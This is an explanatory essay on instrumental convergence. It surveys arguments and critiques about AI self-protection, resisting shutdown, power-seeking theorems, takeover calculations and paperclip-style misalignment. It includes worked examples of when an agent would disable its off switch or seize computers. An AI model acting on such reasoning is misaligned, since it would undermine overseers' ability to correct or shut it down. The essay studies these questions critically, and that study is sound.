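Omohundro put self-improvement first and derived much of the rest from it. A machine that can rewrite itself will produce later versions that can also rewrite themselves. To ensure they all serve its present goal, it has to make that goal explicit and protect it. He thought it would want to study its own design closely before changing anything, because a small mistake could affect everything it did afterwards. Salib predicts a pause because of this danger, but Omohundro expected machines to go ahead carefully. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thought trying to prevent it was hopeless.

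He also expected machines to become more consistent than evolution or markets would make them. Competitors can exploit only the weaknesses they have found, whereas a machine that examined its own code could look for weaknesses nobody had exploited yet. Bostrom is more cautious and sees no general reason for an agent to fix a flaw that does it no harm.

Bostrom's list has no separate category for protecting the measuring system. Suppose a chess robot records its wins in a register, a small piece of computer memory. A robot whose goal is to win real games has a reason to keep the register accurate, but one whose goal is only a high number can cheat, like the ideal agent with a cube counter. The machine with the reward button resembles the second robot, though a factory could still be useful to it.

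In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro rearranged his list into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. He also explained why machines would make efficiency improvements and acquire resources early. An efficiency improvement uses resources once but keeps bringing benefits, so a machine gains more by making it sooner. Resources acquired early can be used for longer, and taking them first keeps them from rivals. He expected a machine to divide resources among its parts so that a little more would help equally in any of them. If a kilowatt would do more good in the cooling system than in the processors, the machine should move it there.

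Researchers still rely on these lists. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls the convergence thesis foundational to current work on AI alignment, and its own list of instrumental goals draws heavily on Omohundro and Bostrom.

### The coffee robot

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee comes to a busy road. It waits for a gap in the traffic, because it can't deliver the coffee if a truck hits it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the robot needs neither a survival instinct nor a fear of death to do this. They sum up the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot without a survival instinct might let the truck hit it more readily than a human would, if that were the only way to save the coffee.

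Stuart Russell used the same robot in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in 2016, arguing that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. He later defended this claim in an online argument with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the human will switch it off.

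Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, because they retaliate. Russell answered that pressing the button was still the best plan in the model as he had defined it. Both were right. Pressing the button has no downside in Russell's model, so even a tiny risk to the coffee justifies it. If pressing it used a lot of resources or was dangerous, the robot would have to weigh that against the risk to the coffee. The model shows that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any instinct to do so, but it doesn't show how often that reason would be strong enough to act on.

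LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. When he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, Russell asked why, and argued that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that connected billions of people and discovered the mistake only afterwards.

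### Ten days of work

A simple calculation shows when self-protection is worth the cost. Suppose an agent can produce one unit of something a day for ten days, and wants to produce as many as possible. There is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off for good after day 3. A precaution that takes one day's work would remove this risk. With a risk of *p*, the agent's expected output is

$$3+7(1-p)=10-7p$$

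without the precaution, and 9 with it. When *p* is 0.5, that is 6.5 units against 9, so the agent takes the precaution. It would do so whenever the risk was greater than 1/7, or about 14%.

The calculation would be the same if the threat were a worn-out battery. An owner would be pleased if the agent replaced its battery and alarmed if it interfered with the switch, but a goal that counts only units doesn't distinguish between the two.

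Changing the goal changes the answer:

| The agent's goal | When the precaution pays |
|---|---|
| As many units as possible in 10 days | The risk is above 1/7, or about 14% |
| As many as possible in 100 days | The risk is above 1/97, or about 1% |
| As many as possible in 1,000 days | The risk is above 1/997, or about 0.1% |
| At least 2 units in 10 days | Never |
| At least 5 units in 10 days | There is any risk at all |
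| At least 10 units in 10 days | Never |

The longer the job, the more the agent has to lose. If it can work for *T* days, the precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1/(*T* − 3), so an agent with an open-ended goal and a very long future has reason to remove even tiny risks.

An agent that wants only two units will finish on day 2, before anyone might switch it off, so the precaution would just delay it by a day. This is LeCun's point about the robot that has already delivered the coffee. The point holds if the agent regards the job as finished and doesn't keep checking its work, unlike Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

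A limited target doesn't always make an agent easier to switch off, though. The agent that needs five units has days to spare, so it can protect itself and still reach its target. It therefore has reason to remove risks that an agent seeking as many units as possible would ignore. The agent that needs all ten can't spare a day, so it leaves the switch alone despite the risk. A limited target removes the incentive for self-protection only if the agent can reach it before the danger comes, or if protecting itself would make it miss the target.

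Impatience can also remove the incentive. Suppose each day's unit is worth only half as much to the agent as the previous day's. The units from days 4 to 10 are then worth slightly less in total than the unit from day 3, so the agent wouldn't give up a day's work to prevent the switch-off, even if it were otherwise certain to happen.

### Constraints and doubts

LeCun's suggestion of adding safeguards to the objective works in this example if the safeguard is strong enough. With a 50% risk, the precaution gains the ten-day agent 2.5 units, so a 3-unit penalty for interfering with its owner's decisions would be enough to make it leave the switch alone. Over 100 days, however, the precaution gains 47.5 units, and the same penalty no longer deters it. A rule against interference that no number of units could outweigh would still work.

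Russell's own proposal is to build machines that want to satisfy human values but aren't sure what those values are. Such a machine can learn something from the fact that a person wants to turn it off. Suppose the ten-day agent thinks it equally likely that each unit does one point of good or one point of harm. It expects the owner to switch it off after day 3 if the units are harmful and otherwise to let it finish. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

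$$\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(-3)=3.5$$

points. If it takes the precaution, it will produce nine units whether they are good or bad, and can expect 0. So it has a reason to keep the switch working. This depends on the agent caring about the good and harm it does and trusting the owner to know the difference. If the owner switched it off at random, the switch would tell it nothing.

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to compare only outcomes of the same length. Thorstad describes a game in which such an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. It collects as many coins as it can in the time it has, but chooses at random between a short game and a long one. The ten-day agent would likewise have no reason to get more working days. Thorstad objects that longer runs are often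 worth having, and that the agent would still choose at random no matter how many coins the longer game offered.

None of these calculations applies to a program that can't consider anything outside its game, as *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* argues.

### Why the actions look pointless

People who assign a task usually specify the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. An owner who knows only that the ten-day agent is supposed to produce units would see that it produced nothing on one of the days. If the precaution worked, the owner would see nothing else, because its whole benefit is to prevent something from happening.

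Preparations can take much longer than a day. Suppose a machine has 24 months to calculate digits of pi. Each month it can either use all its computers to calculate, or use them to double the number of computers it has. If it starts calculating at once, it will get 24 months' worth of digits at its original speed. If it builds for 22 months and calculates for the last two, it will get

$$2\times2^{22}=8{,}388{,}608$$

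months' worth. Nobody could really double a stock of computers 22 times so easily, but even much slower growth can make it worth putting off the main task. Anyone who inspected the machine during the first 22 months would find that it had never calculated a single digit. They might reasonably conclude that it was broken, or that it had stopped caring about pi and become obsessed with computers.

Watching the machine for longer might not reveal its goal, because a machine that wanted diamonds and one that wanted a button pressed could spend those months in much the same way. Bostrom adds that convergence doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. We might expect a superintelligence to seek energy but be unable to guess how, because it could think of methods we haven't, perhaps based on undiscovered physics.

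Helpful behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would keep its promises and look after people if that produced the most digits, as it might in some circumstances. Bostrom warns against relying on this. If circumstances changed and the machine expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating, even though its goal had stayed the same.

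## Attempts to prove instrumental convergence, and their critics

Machines whose goal is digits of pi, diamond or a pressed button would all have a use for factories, but those examples were hand-picked, and counterexamples are just as easy to find. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines one machine whose only goal is to destroy itself and another that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The first has no reason to survive, and hoarding resources would only make the second late. To show that agents with *most* goals would seek power, someone has to define "most" and then count the goals.

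Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, the world consists of separate regions, and an agent moves resources among them to produce more. Most later theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

In Thorstad's simplified account of the model, the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to a new state or leaves it where it is. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in the state. Later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full value, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The best total an agent can get from state *s* under reward function *R* is

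$$V^*_R(s)=\max\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)$$

where the maximum is over all the ways it could behave. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average of this best total over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions, much as a railway junction suits travellers with many different destinations.

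Suppose an agent can go straight to outcome A, or to a hub that leads to B, C or D, and that it stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. Each outcome's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In A, the agent collects the same reward at every step, so the formula reduces to that reward's average, 1/2. At the hub, it can choose the best of three rewards, which is 3/4 on average. The hub therefore has more power than A, whatever the value of γ.

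An agent whose favourite outcome is A should still go to A rather than the hub. But if the agent is patient enough not to mind the extra step, and each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the hub is the better choice for three goals in four.

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on any particular choice of random numbers, so they used symmetry. A reward function that gives 10 to A, 3 to B, 2 to C and 1 to D favours A. Swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D makes it favour the hub instead, so each reward function that favours A has three partners that favour the hub. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four outcomes. Six of them give the 10 to A, and the other 18 give it to an outcome behind the hub. The same argument works for any four different numbers.

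The theorem generalises this. Suppose an agent's possible futures from one state include a copy of its possible futures from another, once we relabel some of the states. Then, for at least half of the relabellings that make a difference, the first state has more power. If two actions lead to separate regions of this kind, moving into the larger region is also at least as likely to be optimal under most relabellings.

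Turner and colleagues apply this to the off switch. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent never leaves, so it has only one possible future there, as it does in A. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of anyone else in the environment. This would be much more alarming, but it is not part of the theorem.

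### Counting goals and training systems

Now suppose A is shutdown, and developers train the agent to accept it. After training, A is the agent's favourite outcome with probability 0.9, and the other three share the remaining 0.1, so only one agent in ten now goes to the hub.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Relabelling the outcomes turns the developers' probabilities into three other sets, in which B, C or D has the 0.9. Three of the four sets favour the hub, as the theorem requires, but the developers ran only one training process, and it produced the set that favours A. The theorem helps predict what happens when someone assigns rewards without regard to which outcome gets which, but it gives no probability that a system trained for a purpose will resist shutdown.

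The theorem also concerns optimal behaviour, and a trained system may be far from optimal. Turner later warned against treating a reward function as specifying a system's goals, since reward changes a network during training and need not become what the network pursues. He was working on his proof in September 2019, when LeCun, Russell and Zador argued about the coffee robot, and he later called their argument really confused. He thought they should have asked how likely seeking power is to be optimal in a given environment, given what people believe about the agent's objective, or how likely training is to teach an agent to seek power.

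### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tries to answer a similar question for an agent whose desires are unknown. He calls the agent Sia and gives every possible history of the world a random score for how much she would like it. Every history has the same average score, and a score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. Knowing that she likes one history doesn't help predict whether she would like another. The histories include Sia's own choices, so she may care about how she gets something as well as whether she gets it.

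Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a machine's desires might be random in this way, but he disputes the next premise, that an agent with random desires would probably pursue the things on Bostrom's list. He proves that for any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, Sia is no more likely to prefer seizing a power station and then calculating pi than staying at home and calculating pi.

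When Sia has more than two options, however, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards plans that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a guaranteed outcome, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme than a single random number. The guaranteed option is therefore more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the values of the outcomes follow a normal distribution, it is the best about 37% of the time, against about 32% for each coin toss. Gallow doubts that this bias favours self-improvement, because Sia can't easily predict what she will do once she is cleverer.

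Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. She gets the better of two random scores if she keeps her desires, but only one score if she changes them. Since all three scores come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three.

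The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, which is close to the hub example. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes, today's is her favourite only a fifth of the time, so she usually waits. But a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she lives. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so with random desires she will probably choose roulette.

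Gallow also points out that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

The best reply came from a reader of an early draft, who objected that Gallow's models leave out the actions people are worried about. Better technology lets an agent do more later, and comparing plans two at a time hides this advantage. Suppose a machine on a straight track has ten turns to reach a target. It can move one metre a turn, or spend the first turn building an engine and then move up to ten metres a turn. It can reach 21 whole-metre marks without the engine and 181 with it. If the target is equally likely to be at any of the 181, the machine needs the engine for 160 of them, or 88%. Yet if we compare a plan that ends at the 5-metre mark without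 the engine with one that ends at the 60-metre mark with it, the target is equally likely to be at either mark. Gallow's result about pairs of plans is therefore true, even though most goals in this example require the engine.

Gallow answered that two of the biases he describes conflict in such cases. There are more plans that begin by gaining power, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

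Gallow's calculations depend heavily on his assumption that how much Sia likes one history is independent of how much she likes any other. Unlike the machine on the track, which cares only where it ends up, Sia might love reaching the 60-metre mark by one route and hate reaching it by another. Other readers found this unrealistic, since an agent would normally give similar scores to similar worlds. Someone who wants diamonds, for example, likes a world with a million diamonds about as much as one with a million and one. If goals are like that, Gallow's calculations probably understate how useful power is. But anyone who argues this is no longer assuming complete ignorance of the agent's goals. One reader thought the only distribution of goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces, which nobody can work out by sampling desires at random.

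### What it means to promote a goal

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The premise sounds obvious, since an agent can always sell spare energy for something else, but Sharadin thinks it sounds that way only because nobody has explained what "promotes" means.

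Bostrom's wording suggests that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This requires a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin shows that the obvious ones fail. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more. If an action must improve on doing nothing, then doing nothing can't promote his goal, although it guarantees that he gets the job. Now suppose he will get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. If an action must improve on not taking that action, then writing to the head doesn't promote his goal either, although it also guarantees success, because he would otherwise get the job by writing to the dean.

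Sharadin's solution is to compare actions explicitly. Doing *X rather than Y* promotes a goal *G* if

$$P(G\mid X)>P(G\mid Y)$$

Bostrom's premise then becomes incomplete, because it doesn't specify the alternative. Some made-up probabilities show why this matters:

| Goal | With no resources | With moderate resources | With extreme resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a stick of gum now | 0% | 99% | 99% |
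| Belong to the middle class | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Keep a button pressed for a million years | 1% | 20% | 60% |

Sharadin accepts that extreme resources are better than none for most goals, but he doesn't find this frightening, because it would make an agent dangerous only if those were its only choices. He compares it to the claim that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. That is true of almost anyone who wants to stay alive, but nobody needs to avoid Brett unless he is about to face that choice. It would be frightening if extreme resources were better than *moderate* ones for almost every goal, but Sharadin thinks this is false. A million dollars is no more useful than one dollar for buying gum, and it would defeat the goal of being middle-class. He also argues that Bostrom's premise still fails on an account where an action promotes a goal by bringing the world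 closer to what the goal describes.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that this framing suits goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible never finishes, and it would compute more digits with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Even when an agent can achieve its goal, there may be a small chance of failure that more resources could reduce, as with the button.

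This is a good answer for maximisers, which feature in most of the alarming stories. But Sharadin can point out that it depends on what the agent wants, and Bostrom had hoped to reach his conclusion without knowing that. An agent might also have some reason to take everything within reach but a much stronger reason to stop at a moderate amount. Sharadin thinks that even if dangerous reasons of this kind exist, they are probably very weak.

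### An element of truth

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to identify what is right about the thesis. He thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments. Turner's theorems, for example, assume that agents add up rewards over time. Tarsney assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, and that we know nothing about its goal except that it isn't indifferent to everything.

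For him, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, and the other two get 25% each. In a strong position, it can give any one of them 80%, and the others get 10% each. If the agent assigns utilities of 1, *u* and 0 to the outcomes, the weak position is worth 0.5 + 0.25*u* and the strong one 0.8 + 0.1*u*. The difference is

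$$0.3-0.15u$$

which is positive for every *u* from 0 to 1. The agent prefers the strong position whichever outcome it likes best.

Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also apply when an agent has to give something up to gain power. When *u* is 0.5, the weaker position is worth 0.625 and the strong one 0.85, so the agent would accept up to a 26% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at the strong position. He adds that his definition covers more familiar aims, such as survival. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, whereas one that survives can usually get the same result by doing nothing, so it gives up no options by surviving.

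His doubts concern prediction. Most real choices open some options and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position has more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. In the other, it can make any one of them three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless. An agent that is hard to please finds only one perfect. Their expected utilities are:

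| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent, for which only one outcome is bad, wants to avoid that outcome, while an agent for which only one outcome is good wants to improve its chance of getting it. Tarsney uses a case of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

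He therefore rejects the premise that convergence lets us predict a superintelligence's behaviour whatever situation it is in. He also gives the best reply to his own objection, which is that absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could be better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. People who fear a superintelligence usually imagine one with a good chance of getting that much power, and for such an agent the problem of ranking positions matters much less. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life, convergence may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

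Even absolute power in Tarsney's sense need not harm anyone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes something to fight over when people want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open how often that would happen between machines and humans.

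### Catastrophe needs a stronger thesis

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that only the strongest would support a prediction of catastrophe. Most people pursue money, for example, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't want to.

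The usual informal argument for the strongest claim is that people will build misaligned machines, meaning ones with goals their makers didn't intend, and that such machines will seek power on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad disputes the step from "misaligned" to "catastrophic". A machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A dangerous machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept that disempowerment.

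Thorstad grants that training can instil the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. But that agent was very simple, and he doubts that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a mistake. Russell has imagined a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours so that it can test cancer drugs more quickly. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this to find a cure, the model refused and explained why it would be wrong.

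The refusal is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. As Dung argued about paperclip-makers, a mind can understand morality without wanting to follow it. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell us. But his objection still stands, because nobody has shown that goals which go slightly wrong in training will go catastrophically wrong in a more capable system.

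Thorstad also makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that it supports the wrong premise. The theorem suggests that a machine already trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that machines will try to disempower humanity in the first place. Turner's conjecture about resources would help to show this, but Thorstad finds little argument for it. He cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might even reduce a machine's options, by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

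Another objection replaces shutdown in the hub example with Dreamland, a set of 100 states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. Of the 103 outcomes that might now be its favourite, 100 are in Dreamland, so by the same counting argument about 97% of goals favour going there. If that argument is sound, developers can make a machine safe by offering it Dreamland. If it fails because any sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is little evidence that agents will avoid it.

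A defender's best reply is to look at particular goals instead of counting states. A machine whose goal is to make cubes can't make them in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains, so it has a reason to stay out. This reply seems right, but it works only because we know the machine's goal.

Thorstad's last objection is that relabelling an agent's values reveals little about the values it is likely to have. Suppose he gives a score of 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be many more ways to rearrange his values so that they favoured a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning.

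However, people have long experience of how human values develop and very little of how a superintelligence's would. Even a small chance that training goes wrong could matter. In the trained version of the hub example, one agent in ten still avoids shutdown, which would be far too many if each were a superintelligence. But uncertainty about training justifies this worry, and counting relabelled goals adds little further support.

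### From "has some reason to" to "will"

Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. To predict whether an agent will pursue something useful, we need to know what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed, and what the agent could do instead.

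Suppose a pi machine expects to calculate 100 billion digits if it keeps cooperating with people. If it took over the world's computers, it would calculate 1,000 billion, but if it tried and failed, people would switch it off before it calculated any. It has a reason to want those computers, but it should try to take them only if its chance of success is above 10%. With a 5% chance, it can expect 50 billion digits from the attempt, so it keeps cooperating. If it later becomes capable enough to have a 50% chance, it can expect 500 billion, so it tries.

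Suppose the machine also cares about people, and counts their disempowerment as a loss equal to 500 billion digits. A successful takeover is then worth only 500 billion to it, so it needs a chance of success above 20%. If it counts the loss as 2,000 billion, it won't try even if it is certain to succeed. It still has a reason to want the computers, because they would calculate more digits, but the loss outweighs that reason. No theorem about random or relabelled goals can establish how large the loss would be for a machine that somebody actually trains.

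## Paperclips, prime-numbered nests and other analogies

Nobody can yet examine a superintelligence to see what it values, so writers on both sides reason from things that people know or can easily picture, such as factories, birds, drivers and ants. An argument by analogy takes a feature that led to some result in a familiar case, finds the same feature in an unfamiliar case, and predicts the same result. Someone who has seen a bottle of water burst in a freezer can predict that a water pipe will burst in a hard frost, because water expands when it freezes. The same prediction would be wrong for a pipe full of oil, however similar the two pipes looked.

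An invented story can rebut the claim that a clever mind *couldn't* want paperclips, because it shows that such a mind is at least conceivable. It can also make a mechanism clear, as the coffee robot example did for self-protection. But it can't show that anything in it is real or likely.

### The paperclip maximiser

LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an old entry in an online forum's encyclopedia, describes an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Like a person with that goal, it might at first collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. It also makes itself more intelligent so that it can get more paperclips. Eventually it turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories and then starts on the rest of space. It does this without any hostility toward people, whose bodies contain atoms it can use.

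A newer entry, Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, adds that the disaster doesn't require a rapid rise in intelligence. If machines already ran most of society, a barely general AI might take over the rest by some narrow trick.

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the machine's utility function more exactly. It is proportional to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts:

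$$U=\sum_i t_i$$

where *t*<sub>i</sub> is the lifetime of paperclip *i* in seconds. One paperclip that lasts a thousand years is worth as much as a thousand that last a year each, so the machine has a reason to guard its paperclips from rust as well as to make more. The billionth paperclip is also worth as much as the first if it lasts as long.

Paperclips suit the story because nobody has strong feelings about them and nobody is likely to build a machine whose only goal is to make them. Curing cancer would be a more distracting example because readers want it to happen, even though a machine with that as its only goal could eliminate cancer by killing everyone.

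Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both writing about paperclips in 2003, and wiki editors have disagreed about who deserves credit for the example. The old LessWrong entry credited Bostrom. An editor of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry deleted a reference to conversations between the two men and credited a post Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians' mailing list, where people discussed future technology. In a message of 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky described hostile AIs that had only computational intelligence and were devoted to making paperclips endlessly. He said this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral make-up.

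Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first used the paperclip example to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence's only goal could be to serve humanity or to make paperclips. He later used the example to illustrate how well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake when designing a superintelligence's goals. He assumed that designers would specify these goals, and warned them to be careful what they wished for.

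### Asking for paperclips and getting squiggles

In the best-known version of the paperclip story, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible but forgets to tell it to leave the Earth intact. The moral is that people should be careful what they ask for. Yudkowsky complained on Twitter in October 2022 that this version was a misunderstanding and that its moral was neither true nor valuable.

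In the story as he meant it, researchers train an AI to do something sensible, perhaps to obey orders safely, and never ask it for paperclips. It seems to have learned what they wanted, but training has left it with a preference that nobody chose or can identify by inspecting its network. Once it is powerful enough, it fills space with whatever best satisfies that preference per gram of matter. This might be a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. The Alignment Forum entry now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to avoid confusion with the factory.

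Researchers call the factory owner's error a failure of *outer alignment*, meaning that people gave the system the wrong objective. The squiggles come from a failure of *inner alignment*, in which the system learns a goal that differs from the objective used in training. The two failures need different remedies. A factory owner can try to improve the request, but better wording can't help if the machine has learned a different goal. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* considers asking for only ten paperclips, which might not be enough if the machine kept checking its work like Bostrom's maker of 32. The essay concludes that nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips and get anything but a massacre. This is plainly too strong for present systems, which people use for small tasks every day, and could be true only of a machine able to carry out a massacre.

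The popular version of the paperclip example has some basis, even if it isn't what Yudkowsky meant. Bostrom blamed the programmers' design, and in 2008 Yudkowsky himself described an AI that covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces because people mistakenly had it measure human happiness by counting smiles.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer story about inner alignment in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* recounts it. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users so that they will pay higher monthly fees. Mink comes to want something that, during training, it can get only by delighting users. When it becomes more powerful, it finds a better source. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might replace humanity with hollow puppets that send it strings of nonsense, which satisfy it more than any real conversation. The company had no chance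 to train this preference away, because no user ever typed such strings. They compare the preference to people's liking for sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. People like sucralose because they have a taste for sugar, though their ancestors never encountered the sweetener.

### Evolution and contraception

In the book's story about sucralose, two aliens watch early humans and try to predict what their descendants will want. One reasons that natural selection favours only the spread of an animal's genes, so humans will want exactly that, and will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce children. The other expects humans to want things that used to go along with spreading their genes, such as tasty food, sex and the company of people they love. The second prediction is correct, since humans still use contraception even though they now understand how natural selection works.

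Unlike the paperclip-maker, these people are real, so they are good evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce intelligent minds that want another. They also show that such minds may not care when they learn what they were selected for. However, they are a single case, and training an AI may not resemble natural selection closely enough for the same thing to happen.

### A prime number of stones

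Yudkowsky and Soares also invented a species of intelligent birds who evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. To these birds, a nest with thirteen stones is correct, but one with nine is not, because nine is three times three.

In a dialogue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a male bird hopes that aliens who thought for long enough would realise what they were missing. A female bird answers that the aliens could learn to work out which nests are correct, much as a creature with no sense of humour could learn which jokes make birds laugh, but they wouldn't care. He protests that by the time they travelled between the stars, it would take them almost no effort to put the right number of stones in their nests. She replies that correct nests wouldn't be even a low priority for the aliens. She thinks love and friendship might be less of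 an accident and could arise in quite a few evolved species, but she is less hopeful about a machine.

The story puts readers in the position of the paperclip-making AI, as minds that don't share someone else's values. They can see that the birds are wrong to expect everyone to agree about stones, yet the birds feel as sure that thirteen stones is right as readers do that murder is wrong. This makes the story a good answer to the argument that kindness must appeal to every intelligent mind because it feels so obviously right.

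The story won't persuade a moral realist, though, because it assumes that moral values are like the birds' feeling about nests. A realist can say that pain matters in a way that the number of stones in a nest doesn't.

### Good drivers and carpenters

The supplement makes a simpler comparison with driving. A skilled driver can handle ice and heavy traffic whether she is going to a hospital or to a greyhound track. Lessons will get her to the track sooner if that is where she wants to go, but they won't make her want to visit the hospital. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about carpentry. One man learns it because he needs a table and his neighbour learns it because she enjoys it, but both need to know how to cut a joint.

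The comparison works well for skill that somebody already has, but less well for how people acquire it. A driver who has only ever gone to the greyhound track knows that road best, and Millidge expects trained AI systems to specialise in a similar way. But knowing only that road wouldn't make the driver more likely to choose the hospital.

### Ants in charge of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He assumes that the humans obey, and explores what would happen through short memoirs written by them.

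In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the ants, one at a time, so they can spear each one. Suppose two wild anteaters a year used to approach a colony, and the humans always killed them in time. With a farm, they might release 300 a year and be too slow with 5% of them. The humans would have 150 times as many kills, and the ants would suffer 15 attacks a year instead of none.

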